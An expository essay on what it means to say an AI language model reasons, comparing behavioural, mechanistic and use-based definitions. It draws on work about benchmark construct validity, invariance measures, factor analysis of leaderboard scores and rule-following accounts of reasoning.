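# Defining reasoning in AI systems by behaviour, by mechanism and by use

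## What a claim that an AI system reasons asserts

People who build, sell and study artificial intelligence (AI) systems often say that these systems reason. Developers market some of them as "reasoning models". Researchers rank them on tests of "mathematical reasoning", and Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* lists "top-tier reasoning capacities" among the phrases in use. Such a claim can mean that a system behaves in a certain way, that a certain kind of process runs inside it, or that someone can rely on its outputs for a certain decision. Each meaning requires different evidence, and a system can satisfy one but not another.

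### The systems in question

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) defines a language model broadly, as any model for producing natural language. The systems in dispute are a narrower class of neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, which their developers optimise to predict how a text continues. These networks predict one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text "Ann is taller than", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine picks one and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. The network computes $p(x_t \mid x_{t-L}, \dots, x_{t-1})$, the probability of the next token given the $L$ tokens before it, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens it can take in. Much of the training text comes from the internet, and Kearns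 points out that people produced such text by thinking, as when they argued about politics, worked through mathematics or recalled history. A network that gets better at predicting this text also gets better at producing passages that look like reasoning, so both sides of the dispute should expect such passages from it.

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its final answer. Asked who is tallest if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cy, a model can print "Ann" straight away, or first write out the two comparisons and note that Ann is therefore taller than both of the others. The extra text can change what the model is able to compute. Each run of the network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, expect a single run to fail, in general, at computations whose length has to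 grow with the problem. The model can get round this limit by writing down a partial result, which later runs take as input. They cite an idealised proof that a model with $t(n)$ written steps, on an input of length $n$, can simulate any computation that takes $t(n)$ steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Whether the text also reports how the model reached its answer is a separate dispute, which Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) presents for general readers.

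A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of text that led to right answers more likely. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), such models write thousands of tokens and do better on some checkable tasks. The name refers to a way of training and does not imply that the model reasons. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) traces the use of "reasoning" through about a decade of papers and argues that the word came to refer to the format of a model's output, with no connection to a logical process.

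### What a test of reasoning measures

Nobody can directly observe an ability to reason. Psychologists call an attribute like this a construct and infer it from things they can observe, as they infer a personality trait from answers to a questionnaire. For the puzzle about Ann, Bob and Cy, the construct might be the ability to work out an order from pairwise comparisons. To test for it, a researcher needs an operational definition, a rule that ties the construct to a measurement. One such rule is to give the model 100 puzzles with three names each and count how many times its final answer names the tallest person.

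A benchmark is a set of questions with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide every benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for the phenomenon, and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems briefly, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

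A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its makers claim it measures. Suppose a test has 100 ordering puzzles, and the tallest person's name comes first in 90 of them. A program that always returns the first name will score 90 without comparing anyone. The position of the name is then a shortcut, a feature of the test items that yields right answers without the process the test's author had in mind. Contamination also weakens construct validity. If the puzzles occur in the training text, a model may simply repeat stored answers. Nwadike and colleagues add a milder form, in which the model has seen the type of question but not the question itself. They suggest that a model that has seen three problems of a type may still have to work out the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand may complete a familiar pattern.

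A score can also understate a model's competence, which is what it is able to do, because a test measures performance, which is what it does on a given occasion under given limits. A model that can order three people may still lose the mark because the test requires a strict data format, a length limit cuts its working short, or the sampling routine happens to pick an unlikely token. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21.1% require specific output formats that can be difficult for models to produce. They recommend testing the format skill separately and allowing retries. They also describe an experiment in which Phuong and colleagues ran the same tasks repeatedly and found that the highest scores came from low-probability outputs, so the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on any one attempt.

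Whether a model with that record has the ability depends on a competency framework, which is a stated rule for what a system must show before anyone credits it with an ability. Running the same experiment more times will not settle the question. One rule might require a model to be right on 95 of 100 first attempts, and another might require it to be right at least once in ten attempts. The same model can meet one of these rules and fail the other.

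### A word without an agreed meaning

Bean and colleagues studied how well benchmark authors handle these matters. They began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing (from 2020 for three of the conferences). A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out all but 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of those, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially modified an old one. The reviewers then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper.

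Reasoning was the target of 18.5% of the benchmarks, against 8.1% for alignment and 5.7% for code generation. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but the reviewers judged about half of the definitions contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact matching was used, alone or with other metrics, in 81.3%. In the reviewers' records, 422 entries describe a metric that needs only the model's outputs, and 32 describe one that needs access to the model itself, for instance to the raw scores behind its token probabilities. Researchers who build benchmarks therefore look almost entirely at outputs, whatever they say about the process behind them.

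These counts depend on judgement. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, chosen at random, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, which is moderate at best. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and the "contested" half covers all the phenomena in the sample, including harmlessness, not just reasoning.

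*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that reasoning typically involves "generating both the final answer and the intermediate steps". On a strict reading, a model that prints three irrelevant sentences followed by "Ann" has reasoned, but a model that prints only "Ann" has not. Another survey, *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025), requires the capacity both to generate intermediate representations and to verify them, so the irrelevant sentences would not count if nothing checked them.

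*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) treats reasoning as the ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from available knowledge. Its category of informal reasoning includes "intuitive judgments driven by inherent biases and heuristics", and no steps need appear. Nwadike and colleagues exclude such judgments. They define reasoning as a search that connects a question to an answer through a chain of intermediate concepts, where both the next step and the moment to stop depend on what the search has found so far. They call near-exact recall of an answer memorisation, and reaching an answer by association comprehension. One of their examples asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and the link between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option. They match comprehension with what Descartes called intuition, and reasoning with what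 he called deduction. A quick associative answer therefore counts as reasoning under the first definition but not the second.

Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, define reasoning as a process of selecting rules and applying them to prior beliefs and current evidence, and they require every application to be exact. They reject both the written chain of thought and search as definitions, although they cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 44.7% of respondents agreed that reasoning involves a search process. Their definition deliberately includes trivial cases, such as a program that answers "4" to every question, which they say satisfies it vacuously. That program does not meet the definition of Nwadike and colleagues, because nothing in it depends on an intermediate result.

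A single survey can contain the same conflict. Højer quotes a 2023 survey by Huang and Chang that defines reasoning as thinking "in a logical and systematic way" but later allows an informal kind that relies on intuition and common sense. Højer concludes that the meaning is not clear at all. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mondorf and Plank (2024) choose the broadest wording they can find, "the process of drawing conclusions based on available information". This definition covers most of the others, so it doesn't settle any of the disputes between them.

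### Three definitions and one result

Nguyen (2026) says in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that disputes over the related term "understanding" often come less from disagreement about the evidence than from different assumptions about what understanding requires. The criteria for reasoning fall into three groups.

On a behavioural definition, also called behaviourist, reasoning is a pattern of success and failure across tasks, whatever produces it. Two systems that would answer alike in all circumstances either both reason or both do not. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the corresponding practice: researchers check whether a model sustains a coherent chain of inference, adapts across domains or revises a conclusion when new evidence arrives. (Mondorf and Plank use "reasoning behavior" more widely, for a system's underlying mechanisms as well as its responses.)

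On a mechanistic definition, reasoning is a kind of internal process, and outputs are only signs of it. Lawrence and Maasch hold a version of this view. They use the term "reasoning zombie" for a system that behaves on the surface like a reasoner but lacks valid internal reasoning mechanisms. Researchers can gather evidence about the process through interventions, in which they change a model's internal state and observe whether the output changes as predicted.

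On a use-based definition, a system counts as reasoning, for a given purpose, if there is good warrant for treating it as a reasoner for that purpose. The same system can therefore count as reasoning for one use and not for another. Some call this definition pragmatic and others call it relational, meaning that it concerns a relation between a system, a user and a situation. Other relations in the literature are easy to confuse with this one. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, would define reasoning by its place among other constructs, so that scores for reasoning should rise with scores for working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. *Machine understanding* (2026) treats understanding as a relation between a system and the thing it understands. Neither relation requires a user with a decision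 to make. The use-based definition is closer to the psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account of testing, which concerns whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben sets that account aside as too thin on what constructs mean.

Suppose that a model solves 90 of 100 ordering puzzles. Someone using a behavioural definition will want to know which ten it missed. If the failures are scattered, and the model does about as well with unfamiliar names, with "older than" instead of "taller than", and with five people instead of three, then the 90 correct answers are part of a broader pattern of success. A competency framework can then be used to judge whether that pattern is good enough to count as reasoning. But if the ten failures are the ten puzzles in which the tallest person's name does not come first, the first-name shortcut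 would produce the same results, so the 90 correct answers are not evidence against it. Højer, among others, has proposed formal measures of this kind of consistency.

Under a mechanistic definition, even a flawless pattern of answers would not settle whether the model reasons. The 90 right answers could come from a network that represents the two comparisons and combines them, or from one that has stored many similar puzzles. A researcher might look for the internal state that represents "Ann is taller than Bob", alter it to represent the reverse, and see whether the model now names Bob. If it does, the result supports the hypothesis that the model uses the comparison. If it still names Ann, either the researcher has found the wrong state or the model reaches its answer another way. How much the ten failures matter depends on the version of the definition. One version might allow that a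 reasoning process is present but sometimes breaks down, while Lawrence and Maasch require the system to execute each rule exactly, every time.

Under a use-based definition, the score can be interpreted only for a particular use. A teacher who wants draft worksheet answers and checks each one may have good grounds for treating the model as a reasoner about order. A warehouse manager who has crates stacked by the model's ranking of their weights, with nobody checking, can expect about one bad stack in ten if the ranking tasks resemble the test puzzles, and has no estimate if they don't. The manager could reasonably refuse to treat the same model as a reasoner.

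## Reasoning defined by behaviour

People routinely apply a behavioural definition of reasoning to each other. If a pupil works out who is tallest among Ann, Bob and Cy, and then solves a harder puzzle with five names, a teacher who is watching will conclude that the pupil can reason about order. The teacher doesn't need to look inside the pupil's head. Anyone who accepts this for pupils needs a reason to reject it for machines. Behaviour is also public, so two researchers who disagree about a model can give it the same puzzles and compare the answers, whereas they could argue indefinitely about what goes on inside it. The definition covers anything that produces answers, so a system does not fail it merely for lacking a brain.

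Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) gives the best-known argument of this kind. Turing asked whether machines can think, but he declined to answer by looking at how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", because that would turn the matter into an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a game and proposed that people should treat a machine as thinking if it converses so well that a human interrogator cannot tell it from a person. Some critics objected that a machine might produce the right words with no thought or feeling behind them. Turing replied that nobody can check the inner states of other people either.

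Turing asked about thinking in general, and his imitation game is a poor test of reasoning. A system that instantly put fifty names in order would reveal that it was a machine, while a system that converses well might get through the conversation without being given an ordering puzzle. Like Turing, later behavioural accounts treat behaviour as the evidence, but they don't require a system to resemble a person.

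The comparison with other people is limited because we know more about them than how they behave. Konigsberg (2026) points out in *Beyond Behavior* that when someone reports being in pain, the listener also knows that the speaker has a nervous system, had a childhood and shares the listener's evolutionary history. A machine's words come with no such support. Similarly, a teacher can judge a pupil's reasoning from a few puzzles partly because the pupil has not read ten thousand similar ones, as a model may have. A behavioural test therefore has to be much more thorough for a model than for a pupil, but it doesn't necessarily have to provide a different kind of evidence.

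### Success that is not a coincidence

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, work out what a more thorough test would have to establish. They imagine Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One right verdict could be luck, so Kevin has to succeed reliably. A wrong verdict in a badly lit room doesn't show that he lacks the skill. Even a long run of right verdicts proves little if he has memorised the labels of those particular vases, or if he is picking out the vases in the worst condition and these happen to be the forgeries.

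Harding and Sharadin suggest that most researchers work with a simpler rule, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of background conditions. For a language model, these conditions include the wording of the prompt, the sampling routine and the way software splits text into tokens. The rule excludes lucky successes and allows for failures under poor conditions, but a model that had memorised the test would satisfy it. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their account, a model $M$ is able to do $\phi$ if and only if there are background conditions under which, reliably across questions, $M$ succeeds at $\phi$ whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing $\phi$. For convenience, they describe a model whose output is best explained this way as "trying", but they take no position on whether models have intentions.

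They also propose a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task. The output should change when a researcher changes something in the question that matters to the task, and stay the same when the researcher changes something that doesn't. Suppose a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model prints 57. The sum is right, but the model will presumably print 57 again if the user replaces 23 with 24, so adding is not the best explanation of the output. In the ordering puzzle, swapping the names Ann and Bob should change the answer, but reversing the order of the two sentences should not.

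Harding and Sharadin acknowledge limits to this test. In some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so researchers have no irrelevant details to vary. It is also unclear how far they must reword a question before it stops resembling a memorised one. No behavioural test can separate two abilities that would lead to the same outputs in all conditions. For these reasons, Harding and Sharadin allow that researchers may sometimes have to examine a model's internal states, which makes their account of capability broader than a behavioural definition. Their treatment of Kevin, however, is close to a behavioural definition. They think it fair to say that he can detect forgeries if he uses a rule of thumb that gives the right verdict on every vase. His success in sorting vases by condition is a coincidence only because there could be a worn Ming vase or a well-kept forgery.

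### Reasoning as a place in a network

This account applies to any ability, so it doesn't specify which tasks make up reasoning. One way to identify them comes from psychology. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other constructs and to things that people can observe. They called the network nomological, from the Greek for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*). Their paper followed four years of work by an American Psychological Association committee on what test-makers should investigate before publishing a test. Psychologists already had a simpler definition from Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test", but under that definition nobody could ever find that an intelligence test failed to measure intelligence.

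Freiesleben argues that researchers should define reasoning in language models in this way. He takes his example from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels:

- At the bottom are narrow tasks. Those that belong to reasoning include continuing a sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ?), judging syllogisms and planning several steps ahead.
- In the middle are broad abilities. Reasoning is one of them, alongside working memory, processing speed, visual processing and retrieval from long-term memory.
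- At the top is a general factor, $g$, which psychologists introduced because people who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others.

Under this scheme, a researcher first writes down the network, then builds a benchmark for each narrow task and computes a reasoning score as a weighted average of the task scores. The score counts as a measure of reasoning only after the researcher has checked that it correlates with scores for related abilities (convergence) and not with scores for unrelated ones (divergence). If the expected correlations don't appear, either the benchmarks are bad or the network is wrong.

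Although all of this evidence consists of test scores, the view goes beyond the strict behaviourism of the first half of the twentieth century, when strict behaviourists refused to posit anything they could not observe. Researchers who use Cronbach and Meehl's method posit an unobserved ability and derive predictions from it, including some about tests that nobody has yet given. If scores on a "reasoning" benchmark turn out to be unrelated to scores on syllogisms, a researcher could conclude that the benchmark doesn't measure reasoning, even if a model scores 90 on it. The definition is still behavioural in the sense that matters for the dispute, because two systems that gave the same answers to every possible question would occupy the same place in the network.

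Freiesleben prefers this view to that of Denny Borsboom and colleagues, who argued in 2004 that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. He says that standard may be defensible for people, but researchers have so far found mechanisms inside language models mainly for narrow behaviours such as addition. If they insisted on Borsboom's standard now, they would have to stop talking about models' reasoning, and Freiesleben thinks such talk is useful for describing and predicting what models do. The two views also lead to some of the same predictions. Freiesleben argues that if an internal cause exists, it should produce the systematic correlations that the network describes.

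The programme is difficult to carry out. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, says that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben answers that psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit dozens of tests, whereas giving a language model another test is easy. A harder problem is that the human network may not fit language models. Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that a model can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is immature. But a researcher who always blames the benchmark will never find out that the network is wrong, and Freiesleben accepts that the network for models may eventually have to differ from the human one. Revising the network also changes what "reasoning" means, which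 makes it less clear that a model with a high score has what people have in mind when they call each other good reasoners.

The correlations also describe a population of models, so they cannot show on their own that any particular model reasons. They show that the test is reasonable to use on models of that kind, but a researcher who tests a new model has to assume that it is of the same kind. Psychologists make this assumption whenever they interpret one person's score. It is riskier with language models because developers can change how they train a model from one release to the next.

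### Unseen questions and new wordings

Claiming from behaviour that a model reasons therefore requires several kinds of evidence. The test must have enough items, and they must represent the task fairly and be free of contamination, which is hard to ensure for standard psychological tests. Two benchmarks built independently for the same task should give similar results. Scores should correlate more strongly with measures of related abilities than with measures of unrelated ones. A score used to choose a model for filling in tax forms should also correlate with success at that task. Finally, the model's answers should stay the same when the wording of a question changes but its logic does not.

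Højer proposes two measures that make this last requirement precise. Write $\kappa(\cdot \mid x)$ for the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token after a text $x$. Let $T$ be a set of changes to the text that preserve its logic, such as reversing the order of the premises. The model is approximately invariant under these changes if, for every change $t$ in $T$,

$$V\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon_T .$$

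$V$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the rewording makes no difference and 1 if the two sets have no token in common. In words, a harmless rewording may shift the model's output by at most $\epsilon_T$.

The other measure concerns valid conclusions. Let $r$ be a rule of inference, for instance that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. For every pair of a text $x$ and a conclusion $y$ that the rule licenses, Højer requires

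$$\kappa(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta_r ,$$

and he requires this to hold for the reworded texts too. The model must give the valid conclusion a probability of at least $1 - \delta_r$, so a smaller $\delta_r$ means a more dependable inference.

Suppose that after the original puzzle a model gives "Ann" a probability of 0.90, "Bob" 0.07 and "Cy" 0.03. After a version that says "shorter" instead of "taller", with the names exchanged to match, it gives them 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The distance between the two distributions is half the sum of 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07, which is 0.20, so $\epsilon_T$ can be no smaller than 0.20, and $\delta_r$ can be no smaller than 0.30. "Ann" is the most probable answer both times, so a researcher who recorded only the top answer would have seen no change.

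Neither measure is enough alone. A program that always prints "Ann" has a perfect $\epsilon_T$ of 0 on every rewording, and only $\delta_r$ reveals the failure. The second measure works only for questions with a single right continuation, because the probabilities after one text add up to 1. When two different conclusions follow from a text, the model can't give both a probability near 1. Højer, who argues that language models do not reason, says that the measures show only how stable a model's outputs are. On a behavioural definition, such stability across a wide enough range of cases is much of what reasoning is.

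Most researchers count right answers instead of comparing probabilities, and the counts can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 ordering puzzles in their original wording. A researcher then writes four more wordings of each puzzle, and the model solves only 63 puzzles in all five wordings. Random errors alone could explain the drop of 27, so it doesn't show that those successes depended on the wording. If the model gets one answer in ten wrong at random, whatever the wording, its chance of getting all five wordings of a puzzle right is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. The researcher should then expect the model to solve about 59 puzzles in all five wordings, give or take five, and 63 is well within that range.

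Scoring each wording separately will distinguish the two explanations. If the slips are random, the model should get about 90 puzzles right in every wording, and a competency framework would still have to specify whether nine in ten is good enough. If the 27 puzzles depended on the original wording, and the model fails them in all the others, it can get at most 73 right in any new wording, which is the 63 plus the ten it missed at first. A drop to 73 or below would show that the original 90 overstated what the model can do with the logic of the puzzles.

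Harding and Sharadin's procedure gives a surprisingly generous result here. The researcher discards any output that fails the test for trying, and an answer that changes under a harmless rewording fails it, so the 27 puzzles are not counted. The remaining puzzles are the 63 that the model always gets right, assuming that its answers also change when they should, plus however many of the other ten it gets wrong in the same way every time. The success rate is then at least 63 out of 73, or 86%, and could be 100%. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence gets weaker as the researcher discards more outputs, but a researcher who follows the procedure should also report the number of discarded answers next to the success rate, because someone who relies on the model will get those answers too.

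Earlier models did badly on tests of this kind. Konigsberg describes a 2023 experiment in which Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence containing a number to grade-school word problems. The correct answers stayed the same, but scores fell by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and other models. GSM-Symbolic, introduced by Mirzadeh and colleagues in 2024, became the best-known test of this type. Kearns cites it among several studies in which trivial changes, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Konigsberg takes the failures as a sign of memorisation, arguing that a person who understands arithmetic would ignore the extra sentence. To support that argument, researchers would need to test people on the same altered problems, since people get distracted too.

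These results come from models of 2023 and 2024, and the training of reasoning models has changed a good deal since then, so they are not evidence of whether a model released in 2026 has the same weakness. A high score on the original word problems doesn't show that a newer model has overcome it, because the older models also had high scores. Researchers have to run the altered problems on the newer model, and preferably write new alterations, since the published ones may now be in its training text.

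### Abilities estimated from thousands of scores

Kearns tried to infer the abilities underlying benchmark scores. He took the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks in the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. The tasks include logical deduction, spotting fallacies, tracking shuffled objects, counting and detecting sarcasm. Models that scored higher on one task tended to score higher on the others. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part that model size could predict.

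He analysed the scores with factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists use to explain many correlated test scores by a few unobserved quantities, or factors. The basic model is

$$B = LF + E ,$$

where $B$ is the table of scores, $F$ holds each language model's value on each factor, $L$ says how strongly each task depends on each factor, and $E$ is error peculiar to a task. When Kearns fitted this to the raw scores, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common, much as $g$ does in people. It also tracked the number of parameters in the model ($R^2 = 0.47$, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Kearns suspected that the factor was only standing in for size. He therefore built an alternative that makes two changes. It lets the factors depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters, and it rescales the scores to allow for the way that they level off near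 chance and near 100%. The dominant factor then gave way to three smaller ones, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by size, but his own comparisons support a weaker conclusion. When he rescaled the scores and left size out, he got almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor broke up mainly because of the rescaling, not the information about size. The new factors also still track size, one of them more closely ($R^2 = 0.55$) than the dominant factor did. The evidence that his alternative model is better is also mixed. It does better than a version without size on two standard criteria that penalise complexity, but slightly worse on measures of absolute fit. It predicted scores on a task not used to fit it with a smaller average error than a rival method from computer science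 (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Which tasks depend on which of the three factors matters more for the behavioural definition. If reasoning were a single ability in these models, the reasoning tasks should depend mainly on the same factor. Logical deduction and spotting fallacies depend moderately on the second factor, but sarcasm detection and causal judgement depend on it more strongly. Tracking shuffled objects and sequences of events depends mainly on the third factor, which appears mostly in the largest models. On this evidence, "reasoning" may refer to at least two abilities that develop at different model sizes.

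That finding is tentative. Kearns let the method find factors in the data and did not test a theory specified in advance. All the tasks are multiple-choice and come from one benchmark. The scorer took the letter with the highest probability under the model, so no model wrote a chain of thought first. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, and its creators said its tests had become obsolete as models got better at reasoning and at acting as agents.

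Kearns also argues against applying the Cattell–Horn–Carroll scheme for human abilities to models, because, unlike with people, a model's parameter count predicts its scores and its training data may contain the test. Freiesleben wants to start from that scheme and correct it where it fails. Kearns's results don't settle this disagreement, because his data contain no separate measure of working memory to check the scheme's predictions against. But they do show that researchers can't assume the human groupings will reappear in models.

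### The charge that Turing narrowed the field

Konigsberg objects mainly to the whole approach of judging reasoning by outputs. In his view, Turing decided what would count as evidence, and AI researchers have inherited that decision without noticing. They rank systems by their outputs and then say that the best ones reason, without ever examining how the outputs were produced. The survey of 445 benchmark papers by Bean and colleagues supports the descriptive part of this claim, since few of those benchmarks used anything but outputs. Konigsberg argues that a set $M(o)$ of mechanisms, including reasoning, memory and shortcuts, could have produced any given output $o$, and that someone who sees only $o$ can't tell which of them did. He says that better benchmarks would not help, because the problem affects every method that observes only inputs and outputs.

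He compares the situation with psychology before the late 1950s, when behaviourists refused to discuss mental processes. He says this changed when psychologists began to infer those processes from indirect evidence. In a 1971 experiment, Shepard and Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether they depicted the same object in different positions. People took about a second longer to answer for every 60 degrees of rotation between the two positions, as if they were turning one of the objects in their minds. Shepard and Metzler would have missed this pattern if they had recorded only whether the answers were right.

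Someone who holds a behavioural definition can accept nearly all of this. The time a person takes to answer is also behaviour. The argument about $M(o)$ works for a single output, but the definition concerns outputs across all circumstances, where memory and reasoning usually produce different results. A model that has memorised the answer to one puzzle will get a new puzzle wrong. Konigsberg's list of ways to get evidence about process includes altering the inputs and testing whether a skill carries over to another domain, and a researcher who does either still observes only inputs and outputs. (The list also includes examining a model's internal circuits and disabling its components, which are not behavioural.) His examples therefore show that a single score on a fixed benchmark is too little behavioural evidence to judge whether a system reasons.

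His objection that training rewards many models for appearing to reason is harder to answer. Developers train these models on ratings from people, who prefer responses that seem thoughtful. This is a serious problem for Turing's game, in which a human judge's impression decides the result. It matters less for ordering puzzles, where the answer is right or wrong regardless of anyone's impression.

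The remaining disagreement is about systems that would give the same answers in every possible circumstance but work quite differently inside, such as the giant lookup table that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. A behavioural definition has to treat such systems alike, and its defenders can say that telling them apart would not improve any prediction of their answers. In practice, though, nobody can test a model in every circumstance, so a researcher may want to know about the mechanism just to predict the answers that haven't been tested.

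## Reasoning defined by internal mechanism

People who hold a mechanistic definition think "reasoning" refers to the process inside a system, and that an answer is only its product. The process therefore matters to them for more than predicting untested answers. A pupil who copies "Ann" from a neighbour's paper hands in the right name without having reasoned about anyone's height. A behavioural definition can deal with this case only indirectly, by pointing to other puzzles that the pupil would get wrong. But the pupil may have been able to solve the puzzle and copied out of laziness. A mechanistic definition gives the natural verdict that this pupil can reason about order but didn't do so this time.

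The process may also explain why success extends to new questions. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) gives the example "Did Aristotle own a coffee making machine?" Most people and most recent language models can answer it, though neither needed training on whether Greek philosophers owned kitchen appliances. The paper presumes that both can chain rules they learned separately, such as one about when Aristotle lived and one about when coffee machines existed. A correct answer alone doesn't prove this, but if the presumption is right, it explains a pattern of success that a behavioural definition only describes.

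In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) also emphasise causes, requiring that the attribute being measured produce the differences in scores. Suppose that ten models' scores on the ordering puzzles range from 50 to 90 only because some models favour the first name more strongly than others. The test then doesn't measure the ability to order people, even if its scores correlate well with those of other reasoning tests, which may contain the same shortcut.

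However, this account doesn't specify what kind of attribute reasoning is. Someone who thought of reasoning as a stable tendency to answer correctly could accept all of it. To turn Borsboom and colleagues' account into a mechanistic definition, one has to add that a particular kind of process causes a reasoner's right answers, and then describe that process.

### Following a rule

In *Responses*, the philosopher John Broome (2016) starts his account of human reasoning from the idea that it is a causal process in which some beliefs or intentions lead to a new one. But not every such process is reasoning. Someone who sees the sun setting behind a tree on a hilltop may suddenly remember that a building once stood there. The belief about the sun caused the belief about the building, but the person didn't reason from one to the other.

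Broome holds that reasoning is something a person does by operating on the contents of their beliefs and following a rule. In Broome's example, someone believes that platypuses lay eggs, and that if platypuses lay eggs, they are not mammals. The person follows the rule of modus ponens and concludes that platypuses are not mammals. The conclusion is false because the second premise is false, but the person did derive it from the premises.

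Following a rule also requires more than behaving as the rule says. Broome thinks a rule must supply a standard of rightness that it is possible to fall short of. If there were no difference between an answer's seeming right and its being right, he would call the rule-following a sham. In his example, someone adds up a long column of numbers and gets an answer that seems right, but knows it could be wrong and adds the column up again. The standard is the answer the person would get most often if they repeated the sum many times, so they can make an occasional mistake and still be following the rule.

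Broome was writing about people, and only part of his condition is easy to test on a language model. A researcher can run a model on the same puzzle a hundred times and see whether one answer dominates. It is much less clear what would count as an answer seeming right to the model, which for Broome includes recognising that checking makes sense.

### Lawrence and Maasch's definition

Lawrence and Maasch adopt Broome's idea of a rule-governed operation and try to state it precisely enough for software. In a newer version, *What is AI reasoning?* (2026), which they presented at a machine-learning conference that July, they emphasise that a system can learn its rules from data, so neural networks are not excluded from the start.

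At each step $t$, a system has a state with three parts:

$$S_t = \langle B_t, E_t, R_t \rangle .$$

$B_t$ contains its current beliefs, which are conclusions it has already drawn. $E_t$ is the evidence it has received from outside, and $R_t$ is its set of rules. When new evidence arrives, or when there is none and the system simply continues, it makes two updates:

$$B_{t+1} = r^{L}(B_t, E_{t+1}), \qquad R_{t+1} = r^{M}(R_t, B_{t+1}, E_{t+1}).$$

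The local rule $r^L$ produces new beliefs. The meta rule $r^M$ can change the rules, although in simple cases it leaves them unchanged. A separate selector chooses which rule to apply, and a stopping rule ends the process.

In the puzzle about Ann, Bob and Cy, the evidence is that Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cy. The system starts with two local rules and no beliefs of its own. It could apply the rules as follows.

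| Step | Rule applied | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z | Ann is taller than Cy |
| 2 | Whoever is taller than everyone else named is the tallest | Ann is the tallest |

The stopping rule ends the process once a belief names the tallest person.

A transition from one state to the next is valid if and only if it comes from applying a rule in the first state to that state's contents. Lawrence and Maasch write that the system must execute the rule exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". Sound reasoning also requires the beliefs, rules and evidence to be true when someone checks them from outside. If Bob is really taller than Ann, both transitions in the table are still valid, but the reasoning is unsound.

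A reasoning zombie could print both of these steps and the answer "Ann" without making either transition. A perfect zombie would behave like a true reasoner in all circumstances, but Lawrence and Maasch regard such a zombie as purely theoretical. They argue that imperfect zombies already exist and that researchers can often distinguish them from reasoners.

Lawrence and Maasch's demand for exactness makes their definition stricter than Broome's. Someone who knows how to add but makes a slip in a long column has still followed the rule of addition on Broome's account, whereas Lawrence and Maasch would count the transition containing the slip as invalid. They make no claims about human reasoning, so they don't have to say that people reason less often than people think. But the word "reasoning" would then apply to machines on stricter terms than it applies to people.

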